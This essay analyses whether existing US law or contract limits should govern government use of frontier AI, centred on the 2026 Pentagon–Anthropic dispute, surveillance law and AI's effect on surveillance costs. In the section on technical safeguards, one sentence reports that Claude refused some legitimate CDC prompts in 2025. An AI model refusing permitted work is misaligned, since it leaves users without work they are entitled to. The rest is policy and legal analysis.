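# Is Existing Law Enough to Govern Governments' Use of Frontier AI, or Should Contracts Set the Limits?

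## The dispute and the kinds of rule involved

Governments buy access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, from a few private companies. Law already limits what a government may do with these models, as it does with wiretaps and missiles. The companies add their own limits, usually in a usage policy, which is a list of permitted and forbidden uses that binds the customer through the contract. A usage policy can forbid things that the law allows, and people disagree about whether a government should ever accept such a restriction.

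The disagreement became a public fight in the United States in early 2026. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration and that year's court papers call the Department of War) wanted an any-lawful-use clause in its AI contracts, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on two red lines, which are uses a company rules out for its model whether or not the law permits them. These were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

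### Who makes each rule, and whom it binds

Eight kinds of rule can limit what the US government does with an AI model. They differ in who writes them and, more importantly for this dispute, in who can undo them.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who can change it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states, through ratification | The same bodies, by large majorities; courts settle its meaning | Every part of government |
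| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress, in the same way | Agencies, and any private parties it covers |
| Regulation | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | The agency, usually after public comment | The agency and the firms that deal with it |
| Executive order | The president | The sitting president, at any time | Executive agencies |
| Agency policy | The agency's leadership | The agency's leadership | The agency's own staff |
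| Contract term | The agency and the company | Both together, though the government often has some powers to act alone | The parties who signed |
| Usage policy | The company | The company, as far as the contract allows | Customers who accept it by contract |
| Technical safeguard | The company's engineers | Whoever controls the running model | Nobody in law; it limits what the model will do |

The first five apply to the government regardless of what its contracts contain. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 would limit the Pentagon's use of Claude even if Anthropic had asked for no restrictions.

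Few statutes deal directly with military AI. A 2023 provision requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and a later one requires yearly reports on such weapons until the end of 2029. Both are reporting requirements. Congress had not legislated on what the department may do with AI models, or how reliable the models must be, as of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing from Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

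Regulations fill in the detail of statutes. For example, a supply chain law that the Pentagon later used against Anthropic requires the Secretary to consult procurement officials before excluding a supplier. The department's regulation also requires the consultation to include a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

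Agency policy ranks lower still, and it includes the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department must notify Congress of changes to the directive but does not need its consent to make them.

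An any-lawful-use clause leaves these five kinds of public rule in place and aims to remove the company's limits. But the buyer is part of the executive branch, which can rewrite three of the five (regulations, executive orders and agency policy) without a vote in Congress, as long as it stays within the statutes. It is also unclear whether breaching an internal policy makes a use unlawful. The clause's effect therefore depends heavily on what "lawful" covers, and the Pentagon's January memo requiring the clause in contracts does not define the word.

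Contract terms bind only the parties who signed them, so a Pentagon promise to Anthropic does not limit how the Pentagon uses a model from Google. The protections also depend on the form of the agreement. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies default clauses and a process for disputes. Anthropic's 2025 award was instead an other transaction agreement, a flexible kind of federal agreement outside those standard rules. Tillipman explains that the protections under such agreements are whatever the two sides negotiated. Often a third company stands between the developer and the government. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir, a data analytics contractor, and in such an arrangement the contract between the contractor and the developer may govern how soldiers and analysts use the model.

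Anthropic's usage policy for defense work was looser than its public one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the defense policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but that it had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

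Technical safeguards act on the model rather than on the customer's obligations. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests, or run classifiers (smaller programs that flag or block forbidden requests) alongside it. OpenAI calls its combination a safety stack. Such measures can stop a lawful use as easily as an unlawful one. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. How much control the company keeps depends on where the model runs. Anthropic handed over a finished model that it could not alter or shut down afterwards. The version for national security customers included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

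### From the awards of July 2025 to the break

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military, intelligence and administrative work (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

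The Pentagon's demand became general policy on 9 January 2026, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026). Most of the six-page memo concerns speed. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, and listed testing, certification and contracting among the areas where obstacles had to be removed.

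Near the end of the memo, in the passage that mattered to Anthropic, Hegseth ordered standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He added that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that second instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model that refuses a lawful request constrains the military just as a clause does. The wording supports this reading but does not settle it. The memo is itself agency policy, made without Congress or a public comment process, and a later secretary could withdraw it as easily as Hegseth issued it.

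Relations worsened after press reports that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials began to suspect that Anthropic might object to particular operations. According to the court record, an Anthropic executive had raised a question about one operation with a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

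Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until the late afternoon of 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would impose a supply chain risk designation, an official finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's product from its systems on national security grounds. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defense needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

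The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. Michael said the department had offered to acknowledge in writing the existing surveillance laws and its own autonomy policies, according to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. Anthropic answered that the text included legal wording that would let the Pentagon set the safeguards aside at will. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused the demand in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, arguing that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance and that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the changeover.

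On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies began cutting off access the same day. The formal determination followed on 3 March, under two statutes, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Negotiations had not quite stopped. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here".

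Anthropic sued on 9 March. A district court in California struck down one designation in August, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the agreement allows "all lawful purposes" and ties its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing laws and policies. OpenAI also runs the models through the cloud, behind its own safety stack. On 2 March, after a public backlash, the company announced additional wording on domestic surveillance. OpenAI named the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

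So two companies with overlapping red lines ended up on opposite sides of the Pentagon's demand. The Pentagon did not defend the uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude. AP's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The parties disagreed about which kind of rule should forbid these uses, and whether the law already did. Amodei said that some mass surveillance is legal today, which contradicts Parnell's statement unless the two men meant different things by the term, as they quite possibly did.

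### Three positions

**Existing law suffices.** This is the Pentagon's view, and Michael has put it most fully. The country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance", he said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), and the department has long had rules on autonomy. In his view, Congress, the president and the agencies make policy, and a single company has no business adding to it. Michael is making two claims. The first is that the law already forbids the dangerous uses, which depends on what the statutes and directives contain. The second, which does not rely on the first, is that a vendor is the wrong party to fill any gap the law leaves.

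**The law lags behind AI, so contracts must add limits.** Anthropic argues that if legislators wrote the rules before AI made certain conduct possible, "lawful" includes conduct they never considered, and a contract that allows any lawful use lets the buyer do all of it. The company that built the model can at least decline to take part. Amodei claimed the right to sell on stated terms, not to direct military operations, and accepted that the company would lose the sale if the government disliked those terms.

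**Legislatures should write new rules.** In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objected a week before the break that a cabinet secretary and a chief executive were settling public questions by haggling. He thought Anthropic was entitled to its red lines but doubted that they would constrain anyone, because the Pentagon could buy from a competitor. OpenAI's agreement partly supported his view, though OpenAI brought limits of its own. In Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said the dispute had arisen "because Congress has not put clear limits" on AI in lethal weapons, and Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, agreed that Congress needed to weigh in on a tool capable of mass surveillance.

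Michael could accept much of this third position, since he too says that Congress should make the rules. Amodei could as well, if contract limits are a stopgap until Congress acts. They disagree about what should happen until then, which may be a while. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares a group of bills on military AI that senators introduced in May and June 2026. Most concern testing, training and human control. Slotkin's would prohibit certain uses, so it comes closest to putting a company's red lines into statute. Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a different role for Congress, whose approval the executive branch would need before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

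## How law can fall behind a new capability

Existing law can fail to control a harmful use of AI in at least four ways, and it is enough only if it avoids all of them. It may permit the use. Its wording may leave unclear whether the use is allowed. It may forbid the use through a rule that the executive branch can change on its own. Or the prohibition may be clear and firm, but nobody outside the agency can enforce it.

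### Four kinds of shortfall

The standard example of a permitted use involves commercially available information, which is data about people that anyone, including a government agency, can buy from brokers and companies. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology in support of Anthropic, says that no statute forbids agencies to buy data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. A legislature may have deliberately allowed a use, so permission alone is not a defect. The complaint about bought data is that Congress never decided whether to allow what AI can now do with it.

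When a rule is unclear, whoever reads it first decides what it means, and that is usually the agency it governs. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous non-lawyers who consulted a specialist in national security law, points out that the Pentagon's autonomy directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". The Pentagon therefore decides what is appropriate for weapons it wants to use. The ACLU and CDT make a similar complaint about surveillance, where intelligence agencies read the Constitution's protection narrowly for data that people have shared with companies.

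A clearer directive would still leave a problem, because the Pentagon writes its own directives and can change them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, said in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the department already has enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a regulatory vacuum. He may well be right, but the department's own leaders control that policy.

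Statutes are harder to change, but someone still has to enforce them. People rarely learn that an intelligence agency has analyzed their data, and courts have often dismissed lawsuits by those who suspect it but cannot prove it. The ACLU and CDT call enforcement of existing surveillance protections weak and open to abuse.

### Why exclude what may already be illegal?

In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*, the Cornell law professor Michael Dorf asked why Anthropic thought it needed exceptions for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in a clause that allowed any lawful purpose. Mass surveillance is not lawful, in Dorf's view, and autonomous weapons would at present do so little to spare civilians that using them would probably violate international law. The clause therefore arguably excluded both uses already.

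Dorf argues that Anthropic was right not to trust the Pentagon to read the law correctly and stay within it. His argument covers unclear law and weak enforcement, two of the four shortfalls. The other two matter as much, and a red line serves a different purpose in each case.

When the law permits a use, a red line in the contract is the only prohibition. Dorf accepts that some mass surveillance and some autonomous weapons could be legal, and Amodei's example of bought data is also a use the law permits.

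A red line in a contract lets the parties replace an unclear legal question with a contractual one. They ask whether an analysis falls within the use the contract describes, rather than whether it counts as a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. This is an improvement only if the contract is clearer than the law. If the contract doesn't define "mass surveillance of Americans", the parties may end up disputing what that phrase means.

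Putting a red line in a contract can also make a rule harder to change, because the Pentagon can rewrite its autonomy directive alone but normally can't do the same with a contract. This is the main reason for someone who supports the current directive to want its substance in the contract.

A red line in a contract helps with enforcement because it gives the company its own legal claim, whereas a citizen who suspects surveillance may be unable to sue. But the company must first find out about the breach. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a violation from a contractor or the press. A red line on its own therefore helps least when nobody is monitoring how the government uses the model.

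Dorf infers from the Pentagon's refusal that Trump and Hegseth want to use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That seems too quick, because the refusal is only weak evidence of intent. The Pentagon has reasons to refuse a red line even if it never plans either use. It would lose the final say on ambiguous terms and some freedom to revise its own policies, and its supplier could accuse it of breach. An official could object to all of this on principle, as Hegseth did when he said no vendor would hold a veto. In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, Nazzaro interviewed Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thought it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law.

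### The lag argument

Anthropic's argument relied more on the law being out of date than on distrust of the government. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that to the extent that mass surveillance with AI is legal, this is "only because the law has not yet caught up" with what AI can do. He pointed to records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, but a capable model can automatically combine them into a full picture of any person's life, and can do this for a whole population.

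Amodei had already made the argument to Michael in private emails, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in its August 2026 order. He wrote that AI was changing what is possible in surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The court also recorded a separate worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. That worry is about reliability and should fade as models improve, while the argument about law gets stronger.

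Just Security's *Questions Congress Should Ask Before Renewing Section 702* quotes a court declaration in which Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, gave a second example. People generally have no expectation of privacy in public places, so a police officer may watch a street. But AI could combine millions of public camera feeds and track an entire population in real time. Kaplan said such tracking might look "arguably compliant with laws written before the advent of AI".

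Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Lawmakers could leave some kinds of surveillance unregulated because they were slow and expensive, so agencies did little of them.
2. AI removes most of the expense.
3. The text of the law stays the same when the expense falls.
4. So "lawful" now covers uses that no legislature has considered.

A law's text stays the same until someone amends it. The argument that the law has fallen behind a new capability depends on what effect high costs used to have, how far AI reduces those costs, and whether legislatures really failed to consider the result.

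### What it costs to watch people

The idea that the cost of surveillance protects privacy is older than the current dispute. Justice Samuel Alito relied on it in 2012, when the Supreme Court considered a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant surveillance would have required a large team of agents and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. The legal scholar Harry Surden had earlier called such barriers structural rights. They work like legal rights, but technology can remove them without a vote or court ruling.

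Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) supplied them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put an FBI agent's time at about $50 an hour, based on pay and benefits of roughly $131,000 a year and 2,600 working hours. They assumed that following someone secretly takes five agents, positioned so that one can always pick up the trail. They added running costs such as fuel and phone company fees, but left out the cost of equipment that an agency reuses across many cases.

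| Method of tracking one person | Cost per hour, over one day | Cost per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250.00 | $250.00 | $168,000 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
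| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper, a 1980s technology, cut the cost of covertly following a car by a factor of only about 2.5, because two agents still had to follow the signal. GPS cut that cost by a further factor of nearly 300, because agents only had to attach the device and remove it. These estimates are rough, and the phone companies' fees date from 2009, but no plausible correction would eliminate such large differences.

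Bankston and Soltani counted the cost of getting the location data but not the cost of reading it. That omission hardly matters for one suspect, but for a whole country, reading the data becomes the expensive part. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Nazzaro that the limit on surveillance used to be collection and is now analysis. Dorf likewise says that under the programs Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, the government could record an ordinary person's conversations but did not have the staff to pay attention to them.

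An example shows how much of that limit remains. Suppose an agency holds 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of records on each of 300 million people. That is about 7,500 words per person, or half an hour's reading, and 3 trillion tokens in total. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read everything for $3 million, or one cent per person. Human readers would need 150 million hours, which is 75,000 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. At $50 an hour, they would cost $7.5 billion, or 2,500 times as much as the model.

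The result does not depend much on the assumed price. At $10 per million tokens, the model is still 250 times cheaper than the readers, and the price would have to reach $250 for the saving to fall to tenfold. But the example leaves out the costs of buying the data, matching records to the right person and producing written reports.

The estimate also leaves out mistakes. A model that wrongly flagged one person in a hundred would produce 3 million false alarms. Having people spend half an hour checking each one would take 750 person-years and cost $75 million, 25 times as much as the model's reading. So some of the old practical limit remains if the agency checks the model's flags. If it skips the checking, it saves the money, but the people wrongly flagged bear the consequences of the errors.

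Computers could easily search text long before language models existed. But as Astral Codex Ten notes, a search for a dissident's name misses every message that leaves out the name. A language model can search by meaning, so it could, for instance, go through a large database of messages and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

The same reasoning applies to war. The amount of information military analysts could process limited how many targets a force could propose, according to *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* from the Center for European Policy Analysis. AI adds possible targets and leaves less time to review each one.

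All this supports the claim that AI removes the expense more strongly than the claim that lawmakers relied on it. Legislatures do not usually record why they leave something unregulated, and they may have been busy, divided or content with the risk. A safer claim is that an old statute's silence is little evidence of what its drafters would have thought of a capability they had never seen.

The conclusion that no legislature considered these uses is also too broad, because Congress has considered bought data. Nazzaro reports that in 2024 the House passed a bill requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying such data from brokers, but the Senate did not take it up. The failure to vote is poor evidence that Congress approved of the practice, though someone who thinks existing law suffices could read it that way, and the bill concerned only the purchase. For bought data, "lawful" reflects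 a decision that Congress started and did not finish. Kaplan's description of a capability that federal law does not address better fits the live tracking of a population through public cameras.

### Whether old rules can adapt without new legislation

Many laws do not mention technology, so they still apply when a government uses a new tool. The Fourth Amendment, for example, bans unreasonable searches without listing methods. An agent who needs a warrant to open a letter still needs one if a model reads it instead.

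Technology-neutral wording only partly answers Amodei, because it extends a law's permissions to new technology as well as its prohibitions. If an agency may buy a database and have an analyst read one file, a neutral rule probably lets it have a model read every file. Neutral wording restores the old level of protection only when the rule contains a flexible standard, such as "unreasonable", and someone with authority applies that standard to the new facts. In the United States, that is mostly the job of the courts.

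*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) gives the fullest account of how courts respond to new tools. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argues that the Supreme Court tries to keep the balance of power between police and citizens roughly constant. The Court tightens the rules when a new tool makes evidence much easier for the government to get, and loosens them when a new tool helps criminals. So police need a warrant to point a thermal imaging device at a home, but they can search a car without one, because cars made it easy to move evidence out of reach. On this view, cheap AI analysis should lead courts to tighten the rules.

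Kerr thinks later cases on digital evidence support this. He calls equilibrium-adjustment the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology", according to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*. Christopher Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, replied to the original article that the theory does not easily explain many of the Court's decisions and does not help with the hardest ones. Kerr concedes that it gives judges a direction to move in but little guidance on how far to go. To fill that gap, Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. Reading the 300 million files in the example above would cost far less than that, though they worked out the rule for location tracking and only hoped it would extend to other methods.

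Even if Kerr is right about what courts eventually do, protection depends on when they do it. The Supreme Court held in 1928 that wiretapping was not a search, and did not reverse itself until 1967. Kerr uses this history to argue that courts should wait. He thinks the justices erred in 1928 because telephones were new and they could not foresee how people would use them, and that this early mistake delayed the right answer. He recommends that the Supreme Court generally decline cases about a new technology until the technology, its uses and its social effects have stabilized.

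Frontier AI is far from stable. The Pentagon wants new models almost as soon as they come out, and Anthropic's 2025 award was to run for two years. A contract could span several generations of models and end well before a court following Kerr's advice would take its first case. An any-lawful-use clause would operate under the old rules for the whole contract.

Early rulings can also lose force as a technology spreads. In 2001 the Court tied its thermal imaging decision to the fact that the technology was not in general public use. Within a decade simple infrared thermometers cost about $50, and Kerr was no longer sure that the decision required a warrant. A similar rule for AI would weaken quickly because so many people already use these models. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the thermal imaging opinion, nevertheless thought that judges should not put off hard questions about new technology,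 and called the excuse that times are changing "feeble".

Kerr also prefers delay because it leaves room for Congress, which he thinks can write more flexible rules than judges while a technology is changing. His theory only partly supports the view that existing law is enough, because he predicts that courts will eventually correct the balance but calls on legislatures to act in the meantime.

Secrecy makes the delay harder to defend. Courts usually adjust Fourth Amendment protections when a criminal defendant challenges the evidence against them. An intelligence analysis that never leads to a prosecution produces no defendant, so it may never reach an ordinary court. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews some intelligence programs, does interpret old statutes in light of new technology, but for decades it did so almost entirely in secret. Laura Donohue, a legal scholar,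 counts six opinions from that court and its appeals court in the public domain from 1978 to 2012, so the public could hardly have known during those years whether the judges were restoring the balance. By early 2021 the number had risen to 88, which shows that the secrecy can be reduced.

Even the public litigation over Anthropic's contract did not settle what "lawful" covers. Judge Rita Lin wrote in her preliminary injunction that the extent of all lawful uses was "not for this Court to answer in this litigation", as the Cato Institute (2026) reports. Cato, a libertarian think tank, agreed with her and said the question belonged to Congress.

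## Surveillance law and AI analysis of Americans' data

No court has defined "all lawful uses", so anyone who wants to know what the clause would allow has to work it out from the surveillance rules. The answer depends partly on the buyer. The Pentagon includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and eight other intelligence agencies by Astral Codex Ten's count. Some of the strictest American rules on watching citizens apply only to the military, but those rules have much less effect on data that anyone can buy.

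### The Fourth Amendment and company records

The Fourth Amendment limits searches, so a court first asks whether officials carried out a search. Since 1967 the main test has been whether they intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If they did not, they don't need a warrant, however much they learn.

Companies hold most of the data about people, and for decades the Supreme Court gave that data little protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips, because he had given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, would leave almost every digital record unprotected if applied strictly.

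The Court declined to go that far in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered phone carriers to produce records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The justices held that obtaining seven days of those records was a search, which generally requires a warrant. The records revealed almost all of a person's movements, and people don't really choose to share them, because living without a phone is hardly practical. The Court described its ruling as narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

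The Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to find the phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the crime. Google's Location History feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 meters. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

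The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that users had chosen to turn the feature on. The justices rejected both arguments, six to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, reasoned that a short time limit gives little protection when officials can pick any two hours from a complete record. She added that people do not share private information with companies "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

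*Chatrie* leaves three questions open that matter for a defense agency with an AI model:

- **When a search is reasonable.** The Court sent that question back to the appeals court. Kagan tied the usual warrant requirement to searches for evidence of a crime, and an intelligence agency may not be looking for any. Lower courts have allowed some foreign intelligence searches without a warrant. The Supreme Court, however, required one in 1972 for wiretaps aimed at purely domestic threats.
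- **Which other records have protection.** Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. He thought the third-party doctrine still covered all of them, although they can reveal as much as location does.
- **Whether the government may buy what it may not demand.** Both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned data that police had ordered a company to hand over.

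The case also took seven years. In July 2025, before it ended, Google moved Location History onto users' own phones, and Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Courts adapted the old rule to a new tool, as Kerr's theory predicts, but by then police had used the tool for most of a decade.

### Wiretaps and the lapse of Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs wiretapping for intelligence purposes inside the United States. To target one person, the government normally has to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which removed the need for individual orders when the target is a foreigner abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director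 of national intelligence instead wrote a certification that set out how agencies would choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collected. The court could approve the certification for up to a year, and the government could then direct American phone and internet companies to help. Each year agencies use the program to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners, according to Michigan Public (2026).

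An American who emails one of those foreigners ends up in the database too. Officials call this incidental collection. *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, puts that term in quotation marks, and it has a point, since anyone who targets so many foreigners knows that some of their contacts will be Americans. Agencies can later search the database for a particular American without a warrant, under procedures the court has approved. Congress put many extra limits on such searches by the FBI because the FBI enforces criminal law, but those limits do not cover the NSA.

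It is unclear how the search rules apply to a language model. The statute defined a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications. That definition fits a name typed into a search box better than an instruction to read everything and report what stands out. A judge could reasonably treat the instruction as an enormous query, but an agency lawyer could argue that it is ordinary analysis of material the agency already holds.

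Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to agree on an extension. Collection has continued because the court approved a new certification on 17 March. That certification should last until about March 2027, according to Resch in *Surveillance for Sale*. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. As of 18 November, it was still undecided whether the annual defense bill would include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages.

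Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats on intelligence, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, have pushed to renew the surveillance program before the new Congress arrives. The timing matters because the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*.

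If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target once the certification expires. An any-lawful-use clause would then permit less surveillance in April 2027 than it does today, even if the contract didn't change. People who worry about the clause usually expect the opposite, that the law will loosen.

The executive branch might try to fill the gap on its own. In June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order that would, if necessary, replace the lapsed surveillance authority. Under FISA, only a statute can authorize electronic surveillance inside the country, so an order authorizing such surveillance would face a serious legal challenge.

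### Rules for the Pentagon

Much surveillance, especially abroad, falls outside FISA and under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. The order allows intelligence agencies to gather information about Americans only in listed categories and under procedures that the attorney general approves. The agencies may not collect foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about Americans' domestic activities. But one of the listed categories is publicly available information.

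DoD Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016, sets the Pentagon's procedures for collecting information about Americans. Intelligence staff must have an authorized mission before they collect such information, and they must use the least intrusive feasible method. When a collection could include information about many Americans, they must consider the volume and sensitivity of the data and what proportion of it concerns Americans. They may not collect information about Americans solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects.

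The 2016 manual also closed a well-known loophole by counting information as collected as soon as intelligence staff receive it, even if nobody ever looks at it. Astral Codex Ten describes officials who say they "collect" data only when they search a database, not when they fill it. The Pentagon's older rules supported something like that reading. Parts of the Pentagon outside intelligence follow Directive 5200.27, which restricts gathering information on people with no connection to the department and forbids doing so merely because they lawfully oppose government policy.

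Two statutes add limits that the Pentagon cannot rewrite. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Soldiers generally may not make arrests or searches for the police, although the Insurrection Act and other statutes create exceptions. Courts have mostly applied the ban to direct involvement of this kind, so the military can often pass information to the police without violating it. A separate statute lets the military share information it collects during normal operations.

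The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to nearly every federal agency. An agency that keeps files on Americans and looks them up by name or another identifier must publish a notice describing the system. The act also forbids agencies from keeping a record of how a person exercises First Amendment rights, unless a statute expressly authorizes the record, the person agrees, or the record is pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity. Agencies can exempt secret files from much of the act, but not from this prohibition.

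Together, these rules support the view that the law already restricts the military heavily and that domestic surveillance is not its job. A Pentagon analyst needs a legitimate mission before opening an American's file, which is more than the Fourth Amendment alone would require for much of this data. Several of the rules came about because the military broke the norm against domestic surveillance in the late 1960s, when Army intelligence kept files on civilians who took part in civil rights and antiwar protests. The Pentagon wrote its restrictions after the public found out.

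These rules have two weaknesses. The executive branch can revise both the order and the manual on its own, and the category of "publicly available" information has grown in ways that would have been hard to foresee in 1981.

### Data for sale

Intelligence rules count information as publicly available if the public can get it "by subscription or purchase". That definition covers both newspapers and commercial databases of where millions of phones are overnight.

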